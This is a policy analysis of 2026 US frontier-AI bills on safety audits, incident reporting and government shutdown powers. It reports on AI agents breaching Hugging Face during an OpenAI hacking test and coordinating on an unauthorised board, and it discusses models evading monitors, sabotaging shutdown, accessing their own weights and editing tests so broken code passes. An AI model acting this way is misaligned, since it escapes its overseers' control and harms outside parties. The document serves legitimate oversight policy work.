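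Much would depend on those minimum requirements. A developer that violates its own plan breaks the law and owes up to $1 million a day. This gives developers a reason to follow their plans, but also a reason to write them vaguely, because "we will take appropriate measures" is much harder to violate than "we will suspend the model within an hour". A developer can also loosen its plan, and has 30 days after any significant change to publish a justification. A company whose model failed the 5 percent limit could raise the limit to 10 percent, start using the model the next day and publish its reasons weeks later. A regulation that made developers publish their reasons before changing the plan would remove most of the temptation to do this.

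### The yearly compliance audit

The June draft gave both jobs to the IVO, but the FRONTIER Act splits them. Once a year, a large developer must hire a third party to assess whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its plan. This auditor needs no licence, but it must have relevant competence, including access to people who know frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make its payment to the auditor depend on the result.

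The auditor's report must describe any significant departures from the plan and assess whether the senior staff in charge of it have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets, security details and the workings of its safeguards, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

An audit like this can catch a company that promises to run a test and then skips it under deadline pressure, which is probably a common way for safety plans to fail. It is less useful when the plan itself is weak, because the auditor only checks whether the company followed it.

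Restrictions on access may also weaken the audit. The auditor is entitled to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may insist that the auditor work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Some restrictions are reasonable for material as valuable as model weights, but an auditor who has to compare thousands of activity logs with a written plan from memory will miss things.

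### Licensed assessors

IVOs judge whether a developer's plan is good enough, and only very large developers have to hire one. To get a licence, an IVO applicant gives the Under Secretary its own plan, which covers the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use, the qualifications of its staff, and how it would keep up as the technology changes. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation. No assessor could meet that standard if it is read literally, because an assessor can report a problem but cannot ensure that the developer fixes it.

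An IVO reports at least every six months, and its work covers internal use as well as public release. Each report starts a clock:

- **Day 0.** The developer and the Under Secretary receive the report at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over it first.
- **Day 14.** The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations.
- **Day 21.** The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
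- **Day 30.** The developer sends the opinion and a summary to the Under Secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the IVO's report.

These deadlines are the latest the bill allows. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to send a supplemental report. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident. An IVO that believes a catastrophe is imminent must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then consider an emergency order.

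The bill provides no clear remedy when a company's response is inadequate but the risk is not imminent. Suppose an IVO finds that a company's monitoring software misses half of a model's attempts to get around it, and recommends a replacement. The company replies that it will think about it. On day 21, the IVO judges this response inadequate. By day 30, the Under Secretary has the IVO's opinion and the public has a redacted copy of the original report, but the bill does not require anyone to publish the opinion. The company has met every deadline and owes no fine, because the penalties in section 5 apply to a developer that withholds access or fails to respond, not to one that responds but declines the recommendation. A provision on "circumstances mandating corrective action" in the Under Secretary's rulemaking powers might support a stronger remedy, but it appears in a list of rules for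 IVOs, and a developer would surely contest its use.

Publication would still be useful because customers and insurers could read the IVO's original finding, unless the developer had redacted it, and people who were later injured could present it in court. S. 2938 would provide much less of this benefit because it classifies its test results.

#### Losing a licence

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, if it seriously departs from the plan, if its methods become obsolete, or if it loses its independence. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models the IVO verified turn out to lack acceptable mitigation. The June draft had no exception to that last rule, so an IVO could have lost its licence because a developer ignored its advice. The FRONTIER Act protects an IVO that identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and can attribute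 the failure to the developer.

The exception should encourage IVOs to report flaws. An IVO may lose its business if it misses a flaw, but it keeps its licence if it reports one, whatever the developer does. However, the developer chooses and pays the IVO, which weakens that incentive. There are only about five possible clients, so an IVO that works for two of them loses half its income if one leaves. The bill leaves conflicts of interest to regulation, and its ban on payment by results covers only the yearly compliance auditor.

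Lawsuits would do little to discipline IVOs. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless the victim proved by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Incompetence alone would not make an assessor liable. The immunity may be necessary to have any assessors at all, since few firms would accept liability for a billion-dollar disaster in return for a consulting fee.

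#### One verdict or several

The June draft required an IVO to judge a developer's safeguards "for each category of catastrophic risk", including evasion of human control. July's FRONTIER Act requires an assessment of catastrophic risk mitigation but omits that phrase. An IVO could therefore write at length about bioweapons, where the tests are better, cover loss of control in a paragraph, and give a single overall verdict. The Under Secretary could still require separate findings by regulation, but restoring the phrase would put that requirement in the bill itself.

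### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

An IVO measures everything against one standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls it the benchmark for IVO assessment. Mitigation is acceptable when it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The bill gives no formula, but the natural reading is that a model passes if

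expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm if it happens,

with the safeguards in place.

Consider a model that sometimes evades its operators' controls. The numbers here are invented. It brings $20 billion a year in benefits and carries out 10 million long tasks a year. In 1 task in 1,000 it gets around a control, which makes 10,000 evasions a year. Nearly all are harmless, but 1 in a million leads to a catastrophe that costs $500 billion. The expected loss is

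10,000 × 1/1,000,000 × $500 billion = $5 billion a year.

The model passes by a wide margin. But if 1 evasion in 100,000 ends in catastrophe, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. If the developer then adds a monitor that stops nine out of ten evasions, the expected loss falls back to $5 billion and the model passes again.

The verdict depends on the fraction of evasions that end in catastrophe. Testers can count evasions, but they cannot measure this fraction because no evasion has yet ended in catastrophe. By the 3/n rule for events that have never been observed, testers would need to see 300,000 harmless evasions to show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 is catastrophic, and this model would take 30 years to produce that many. An IVO would therefore have to rely on judgement, and two competent assessors' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten or more.

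The test behaves strangely at the extremes too. Federal agencies put a money value on preventing a death when they assess regulations, and the Transportation Department has recently used about $13 million. At that rate 50 deaths come to $650 million, so a model that was certain to kill 50 people every year could pass if it brought in a billion dollars. At the other end, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction works out at

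1/1,000,000 × 8 billion × $13 million ≈ $104 billion a year,

and almost no model could pass. Whether an assessor includes extinction in the sum, and at what probability, could matter more than anything in the developer's safety plan.

The bill excludes smaller harms because each incident must meet the threshold for catastrophe on its own. If a model's evasions caused 1,000 separate incidents a year at $10 million each, none would count, even though the harm would total $10 billion.

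Another weakness is that the test compares a model's total benefits with its total risks. In a negligence case, American courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented. By that standard, the developer in the first example should buy the monitor if it costs $10 million, because it would prevent $4.5 billion in expected losses. The model would pass the FRONTIER Act's test without the monitor. The more valuable a model is, the more avoidable risk it can pose and still pass. The benefits may go mainly to the developer and its customers, even though everyone bears the risk.

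In partial answer, the sponsors can fairly say that any standard short of a ban accepts some risk, and that the Food and Drug Administration weighs benefits against risks when it approves drugs. But that agency relies on clinical trials in which both have already been observed. Nuclear regulation may be a closer comparison, since it also deals with disasters too rare to observe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines aim to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below about 1 in 10,000 a year, regardless of how much electricity the plant sells. A similar ceiling for frontier models would rest on the same uncertain estimates, but developers could not use a model's profits to justify more danger. Congress could also require any precaution that costs much less than the harm it is likely to prevent.

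### Missing metrics and missing assessors

A sceptic can object that the whole scheme depends on a profession and a science that do not exist yet. There is no agreed metric for loss of control or agreement on what rate of evasion counts as safe. Dario Amodei told senators in 2023 that the science of testing was immature, and MIRI considered autonomy much harder to test for than weapons. A licence applicant must still propose metrics, and the Under Secretary must declare them adequate.

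Under the bill's timetable, a very large developer's duty to hire an IVO begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client. If the rules take 180 days and the first licence another six months, developers would have until about two years after enactment to hire one, and the first report could come six months after that. If the Under Secretary reads "adequate to ensure" strictly and licenses nobody, the duty never begins. A lenient reading avoids the delay but means approving methods that may not work.

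Having only a few licensed firms would threaten the independence of audits more than their speed, because people who can assess a frontier model have mostly worked for, or with, the companies that build them. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (2026), from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, argues that the shortage would have the same effect as a ban. It compares the system to bridge inspection in a city where three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months. This overstates the danger for newcomers, as the newsletter partly concedes, because only very large developers need an IVO. Five companies with two reports each would need ten a year, and section 5 does not require developers to wait for a report before releasing a model.

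The sponsors anticipated some of these problems. The bill lets an IVO subcontract specialised work, so a general audit firm could hire a small group of experts to test for evasion and remain responsible for the result. Expert panels would advise the Under Secretary on licences. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report annually on whether there are enough IVOs and whether they are independent.

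One can also reasonably argue that demand has to come first, because nobody will build a firm that measures loss of control until somebody has to buy the measurements. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, had criticised the June draft but praised the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions", according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less favourable, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. The new bill also dropped the June draft's section protecting employees against retaliation. This weakens the audits, because an assessor who depends on the developer's records often needs an insider to point out which ones are missing.

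Some of the companies want federal rules. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dates OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework to June 2, two days before the House draft appeared and the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. By September OpenAI's lobbyists were backing regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act, according to Amuse on X's summary of Washington Examiner reporting. Support from a company that would have to hire an IVO is some evidence that the duties are workable, but it may equally mean that they are not very demanding.

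Anthropic circulated its own bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), which relies on an October Politico report, describes evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

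Representative Josh Gottheimer wanted to go further than either. He pressed for mandatory government review of the most advanced models and said that third-party audits alone were not enough, as Amuse on X also reports. His approach would avoid the conflict of interest, since federal examiners do not depend on developers for future business. But it would not produce a metric for loss of control, and the government would have to recruit examiners from the same few people.

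### The outlines of November 19

On November 19, 2026, Trahan outlined revisions to the FRONTIER Act that would address several of these weaknesses. Evaluators would be guaranteed access to what they need, the government would assign them to developers, and officials could order a developer to correct a problem.

Assignment is probably the most valuable of the three, because auditors would no longer have to please a developer to keep its business. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own, provides good evidence for this. For some factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment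 changed several things together, the results can't be attributed to assignment alone, which suggests that Trahan should look at payment and rechecking too. Smokestack readings are much easier to recheck, though, than a judgement about whether a model might escape.

Correction orders would let officials act when safeguards are "inadequate" but danger is not "imminent". For example, officials could set a date for replacing the monitor that misses half of a model's evasions without having to claim that a catastrophe was close. The usefulness of these orders will depend on the legal wording. If officials could issue one only after an IVO's adverse opinion, the orders would not apply to any developer below the top tier. Developers will also want a way to appeal, and a long appeal could delay a fix until it was no longer useful.

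Guaranteed access seems like a smaller change because the FRONTIER Act already fines very large developers that refuse an IVO's reasonable request. It could still help if it limits the security restrictions developers may impose, particularly on the yearly auditors.

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act the same day. It is unrelated to Senator Warner's bill of the same name. No full text of the proposal, or of Trahan's revisions, had appeared by December 1. Without a full text, the three sponsors' proposal has no legal definition of a covered developer or of loss of control, and readers cannot tell whether a developer could fail an evaluation and still continue its work.

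## Reporting incidents to the government

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO may report as rarely as every six months, so its first account of an escape could arrive long after the event. The developer's staff will usually know much sooner, and most of the 2026 proposals would require the company to tell the government. The Office of Congressman Nathaniel Moran, in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, argued that the United States had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model. His bill, H.R. 9477, is almost entirely about incident reporting. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25, 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

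### What starts the clock

Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, a category that includes loss of control, from when it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. If an engineer sees that an agent has logged in to a computer outside the test network, the 72 hours probably start then, even if she doesn't think it is an incident, because the wording depends on what the known facts would lead a reasonable person to believe. The legal department would not need to know first, since courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. Congress set the same deadline and a similar trigger in a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

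Moran's House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), gives a developer seven days to report after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. That wording is slightly more lenient toward a company that has all the facts but has not drawn the obvious conclusion. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days after the company "becomes aware" of a covered incident.

Under all three wordings, developers have to report only the incidents they find, so a developer with poor monitoring would file fewer reports than a careful competitor and appear safer. Representative Trahan's outline of November 19 would address this by adding incidents that a developer should have known about. It would also add near misses, and deception of developers, which the July bill covers only under several conditions. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)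 reported a week later that no bill text had followed, so "should have known" still has no legal test. One workable test would be whether the monitoring promised in the developer's safety plan would have caught the incident. If the plan says staff review agents' network traffic every day, the developer should know about a connection to an outside server by the next day.

| Proposal | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report | Highest fine for silence |
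|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Center for AI Standards and Innovation; state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Facts that support a reasonable belief in a critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and state attorneys general who opt in; law enforcement in the 24-hour cases | $1 million a day |
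| AI Kill Switch Act | Awareness of a covered incident | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | $2 million a day |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 7 days; sooner for imminent or ongoing serious harm | Secretary of Commerce | $2 million a day |
| Cantwell framework | A serious incident | Prompt, with no number of days | Not specified | None specified |
| Trahan's November revisions | Would add near misses and incidents the developer should have known about | No bill text | No bill text | No bill text |
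| S. 2938 | Nothing; no duty to report incidents | None | Energy Department, if it asks for material | None for an unreported incident; at least $1 million a day for refusing a request |

The June draft set an ordinary deadline of 15 days for reporting incidents, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The duty to report applied to every frontier developer, not only the large ones, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors shortened the ordinary deadline to 72 hours when they turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act.

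The sponsors also changed who receives the most urgent incident reports, which looks like a mistake. In the June draft, a 24-hour report went to the Commerce Department's technical centre. In the FRONTIER Act, it goes to "a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction", which could be a police department with no AI specialists. The 72-hour duty to tell the Under Secretary applies "except as provided" in the paragraph on urgent reports. Read literally, this could mean that the report to law enforcement replaces the one to the Under Secretary, whose office has the expertise but would then receive reports of every incident except the deadliest. The sponsors probably intended to require both reports, and adding the words "in addition" would make that clear.

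### After the report arrives

A report under the FRONTIER Act must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, and state whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later, which is necessary because a complicated escape may take longer than the 72-hour deadline to understand. The Under Secretary must review every developer's report and limit access to staff who need to know.

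State attorneys general who opt in would receive copies of incident reports and could sue a developer that fails to report. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* explains that the act would stop states from imposing new reporting duties of their own, which makes access to the federal reports important to them. In a document on the June draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended this arrangement as a way to keep the federal government from becoming "a single point of failure". The protection is incomplete because if the US Attorney General sues over the same violation, the state's case stops until the federal one ends, and a weak federal settlement could end both.

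Moran's bill would require notice to ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of any supplemental report. It would not require notice of an ordinary first report about an incident that is already over, so Congress might never hear about it unless the developer sent a supplement. Senator Cantwell proposed a secure channel to China for AI incidents that could threaten either country, according to MeriTalk.

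The public would learn very little under any of these bills. Both the AI Kill Switch Act and Moran's bill exempt reports from freedom-of-information requests. The FRONTIER Act requires an annual report to Congress and the president, starting by January 1, 2028, but the information in it would be anonymised and aggregated. When the sponsors announced the bill, a supporter quoted by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office called the recent escape from a developer's test environment "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But section 4 keeps the report of such an incident confidential, so customers would have to wait for the annual report, which would not name the company. A better rule might require a short public notice after the developer had fixed the weakness, omitting details that would help someone repeat the attack.

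#### The price of silence

A company tempted to hide an incident could estimate the cost as

expected fine = chance of discovery × days of silence × daily fine.

If a company stays silent for a year and has a one-in-five chance of being discovered, its maximum expected penalty is $73 million under the FRONTIER Act and $146 million under either of the other two bills. A company about to sell shares worth billions might accept that. The AI Kill Switch Act also forgives a "de minimis" violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company could argue that a late report is such a violation, which would extend the deadline from 15 days to about 45.

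The chance of discovery depends largely on insiders. The FRONTIER Act lets any member of the public, presumably including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident, but, as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, it gives insiders no way to report violations. The Under Secretary is free to ignore an incident report, and the bill has no remedy for an employee fired for sending one. The June draft would have given that employee reinstatement and double back pay with interest.

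### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began as an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. OpenAI said the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", according to a Roll Call report quoted by Broadband Breakfast. The agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and the company moved to contain them. It told the public the next day.

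METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

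The June draft covers the breach most clearly. Its list of critical safety incidents includes loss of control and any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, with no exception for tests. An isolated environment that fails to contain a model surely counts as a failed measure.

**The FRONTIER Act** very likely covers it too. OpenAI could argue that the agents were doing the task they were given in the evaluation, but against the wrong target, and that it stopped them once it found out. But the attack had ended a week before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source, and a company can hardly control agents whose actions it does not know about. Any deception of OpenAI might also be reportable if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The exception for tests would not help, because this evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, not deception.

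The AI Incident Reporting Act probably covers the breach, if the Commerce Department had designated the models in advance. The bill has an exception for tests, which Moran's announcement does not mention. It excludes behaviour only if an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour was the sole cause, the model is not in production deployment, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment. Even if OpenAI met all three conditions, the exception does not apply to a separate duty to report capabilities that could materially help offensive cyber operations, and breaking into a real company is good evidence of those capabilities.

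The Cantwell framework would cover the breach on several grounds. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to report an incident if it involved dangerous hacking abilities, if an essential safeguard failed, or if they lost control of an autonomous agent.

**The AI Kill Switch Act** might not cover the incident, first because a covered company must offer the technology to third parties and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. An unreleased model has no customers. GPT-5.6 Sol had customers only if it was already on sale, and a model released in 2026 had no revenue in 2025. A court could avoid this result by deciding that OpenAI is a covered company because of its older products and that the duty then extends to every expensive model it runs. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also rewrite the definitions of a covered company and covered technology.

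Neither solution removes the second difficulty, because a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so its supporters could argue that the exception ended when the agents left that environment. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" does not require a controlled environment and that the evaluation was still running. The wording slightly favours OpenAI, though a judge might be unwilling to call an attack on another company's computers a test. The Secretary cannot change this part of the definition.

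S. 2938 would classify the breach as an adverse AI incident because the agents broke their operators' rules and went beyond their intended scope. But in the bill, that category determines what the Energy Department should test for. OpenAI could lawfully have not reported the breach until the department asked for material that revealed it.

#### Would a report have come sooner?

If the reporting periods had started on July 20, OpenAI would have had to report by July 23 under the FRONTIER Act, by July 27 under Moran's bill, and by August 4 under the AI Kill Switch Act. The June draft's 15 days appear to run from the incident itself, so its deadline would have been July 26. OpenAI told the public on July 21, before all of these deadlines. The important delay was the nine days OpenAI took to discover the source of the attack after it started, and no reporting deadline in the introduced bills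 would have shortened it.

Trahan's "should have known" standard might have required a report by July 14 or July 19, if she keeps the 72-hour deadline. The earlier date assumes OpenAI should have noticed unauthorised traffic on July 11, and the later one that Hugging Face's disclosure should have prompted a check on July 16. Fines of $1 million a day would have been trivial for OpenAI, but the standard would give a developer a reason to watch its agents during a test as well as afterwards.

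The FRONTIER Act's public reporting channel might also have helped. Hugging Face could have used it on July 16 to tell the Under Secretary that it suspected an AI agent. An official could then have asked the few companies that run agents that capable to check their logs. The bill does not direct anyone to match victims' reports with developers, and it lets the Under Secretary leave public reports unread.

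### Rules written for released products

The text of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, before either company had disclosed the breach. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) presented the two together. The sponsors wrote the bill mainly for a commercial service that goes wrong while customers are using it. Tests based on outside availability and revenue are reasonable ways to identify such services, and they exempt researchers whose systems nobody else relies on.

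Reporting laws that begin at a model's release work badly for loss of control, which can happen earlier, when the model's behaviour is least familiar. During internal testing, a model may have fewer safeguards, since measuring its full hacking ability can require switching them off. Testers may also deliberately encourage dangerous behaviour. The July breach had victims outside OpenAI even though one of the models involved had no outside users.

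Developers still shouldn't have to report everything that happens in a test. A model that attacks a simulated bank in a hacking evaluation is doing what the testers hoped to observe, and there is nothing urgent to report if the agents reach only computers that the testers set up for them. The exception should end when they reach anyone else's computer, whatever the evaluation was for. Moran's bill already uses a boundary of this kind for attempts to transfer model weights "outside of a testing environment". The AI Kill Switch Act could adopt the same wording for all covered incidents.

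A boundary based only on effects would still miss incidents that only luck prevented. Suppose an agent finds a way out of its test network, but the server it tries to reach is offline for maintenance. Nothing outside the test has changed, yet the developer's safeguards have failed just as badly as if the server had been running. Moran's bill requires a report when a serious incident was reasonably likely and only chance, or another factor unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented it. The near-miss rule would not apply if the developer's own firewall had stopped the agent. Trahan could use this distinction in her revisions, which do not yet define a near miss.

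### Over-reporting, trade secrets and self-incrimination

Over-reporting is a greater concern with Moran's bill than with some other texts, because the bill covers behaviour that suggests a model is "attempting" to deceive its operators or circumvent safeguards, with no minimum harm. If a company's agents carried out 10 million tasks a day and one in a million included such an attempt, the company would file 10 reports a day, or 3,650 a year. An official who spent a working day on each report could review about 230 a year, so this one developer's reports would require about 16 full-time officials.

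The bill directs the Commerce Department to minimise duplication and unnecessary burden, which should allow it to accept one weekly summary of familiar, unsuccessful attempts and require a separate report for anything new or successful. NASA collects roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots and other aviation workers, most of them about problems that caused no accident, so volume alone is not a reason to give up on minor reports.

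Trade secrets are a more practical concern, because a useful report may describe how a company's safeguards work and how an agent got past them. Those details could also help a competitor or a hacker. Moran's bill offers the best protection. It exempts reports from federal, state and local disclosure laws, preserves trade-secret protection and attorney-client privilege, and applies the same limits to any agency that receives a copy. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar disclosure exemption. Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act has none, although it would send copies to every state attorney general who opts in, and each state has its own open-records law. The Under Secretary could write rules for secure transmission, but an explicit exemption would be safer.

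Companies may also object that the government would be forcing them to incriminate themselves. The Supreme Court has held since 1906 that corporations have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, but the risk of penalties could still discourage them from reporting. If a developer lost control because it ignored its own safety plan, reporting the incident under the FRONTIER Act would give the Attorney General evidence for a separate fine. Its lawyers would therefore have a reason to decide that an ambiguous event was not a loss of control, and the lack of a definition would make that easier. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a report could also lead the government to order a shutdown.

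Moran's bill would remove most of this disincentive. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, whether in a civil, criminal or administrative proceeding. The developer would still be liable for the underlying conduct, so Hugging Face could use its own server logs to sue OpenAI. Officials could also use the report to respond to a danger or to punish a breach of the reporting duty.

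The protection goes too far in barring federal, state and local governments from using the information to "regulate" the developer that supplied it. If a report showed that a company's test network had a dangerous flaw, the department could respond to the immediate risk, but the company could contest a lasting rule based on that report. Congress could instead protect a developer from fines over what it promptly and honestly reports, while letting agencies base safety rules on what they learn. The Federal Aviation Administration already has a similar arrangement with pilots. It generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, and it can still change the rules for everyone.

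## Shutdown requirements and emergency orders

A report of an escape is useful only if somebody can then stop the system. Press coverage tends to use "kill switch" for both a company's duty to be able to stop its own system and an official's power to order a stop. The AI Kill Switch Act contains both, while the FRONTIER Act contains only the power to order a stop. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could therefore order a company to stop a model without knowing whether the company still had the means to do it.

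### The duty to keep a switch

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, puts the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference, which is the running of a trained model to produce output
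- cut off everyone who uses the system
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The bill covers a company if it operates a system whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. Because the definition applies to a system's operator even if another company developed it, a cloud company that resells another firm's model could also be covered. This is sensible because the developer may have no control over the reseller's servers.

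The revenue test works less well because a new model has no revenue from the previous year. If the test applies to each model separately, a developer that replaced its leading model every six months might never be subject to the duty for any of them, unless the Secretary rewrote the definitions.

The four abilities also cover only finished systems. A company would not need to be able to stop a training run, during which a model may already be using tools and writing code.

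According to DW, there are different levels of kill switch for different kinds of failure. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill requires companies to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. But on throttling, the bill's text only requires the Secretary to consider a graduated approach, in which a company might slow a system, disable one of its abilities or move its work to a backup or an earlier version. Congress should probably make the move to a backup or earlier version compulsory for systems that hospitals or power companies rely on, since an abrupt stop could itself hurt people. The department would also publish voluntary shutdown standards, but these are due 180 days after enactment, so companies might have to build their switches 90 days before seeing them.

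A company that fails to maintain these abilities would owe up to $2 million a day. However, the bill exempts any violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A shutdown switch that fails surely has a technical defect, and the exemption applies to the whole section, so a company could argue that it owes nothing if it repairs the switch within 30 days, even if the switch failed during an emergency order. Thirty days is reasonable for a fault found in a drill, but Congress should exclude emergencies from the exemption.

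### What counts as a covered incident

The Secretary could order a stop only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
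- a loss-of-control scenario

In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitor, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unauthorised access to weights is a useful early warning because a system usually needs its weights before it can copy itself elsewhere.

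Only the second kind of incident requires any harm, and its thresholds are far below those of the FRONTIER Act, although Crowell & Moring describes the power as applying when AI systems "cause certain catastrophic incidents". A coding agent that edits a customer's tests so that a broken program passes is pursuing an unintended goal, so its behavior arguably meets the definition of loss of control. The bill instead limits the power by requiring the ordered action to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. For the coding agent, that might mean disabling its permission to edit tests.

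The definition is also too narrow in one respect, because it requires an incident to have already happened. Suppose a model disables its monitor in half of all tests, and its developer plans to connect it to a power grid next week. Behavior in tests does not count as an incident, so the Secretary would have to wait until something went wrong outside them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act on the same evidence, because it requires a risk rather than an incident.

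### Four ways to order a stop

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate negotiators' draft | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Under Secretary for AI Security | Federal government; details unsettled | Federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request |
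| Required finding | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | The model is unsafe; legal test unsettled | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage |
| What the order can stop | The running system and access to it | Development, deployment or internal use | Release | Release or use |
| Duration | No limit | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Unsettled | Not public |
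| Challenge | Petition to the Secretary; federal appeals court | Hearing at the Commerce Department; court review after a final order | Federal court | Judge rules before the stop |
| Penalty for defiance | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day per violation; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | Unsettled | Not public |

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there is no time. The order would take effect when the government serves it. It could cover the whole model or only certain users and purposes, and it could let the developer continue if specified safeguards are in place.

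The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40. A provisional order lapses by day 45, which leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order. If the Secretary doesn't issue one in time, the halt ends, and the government cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times with new written findings.

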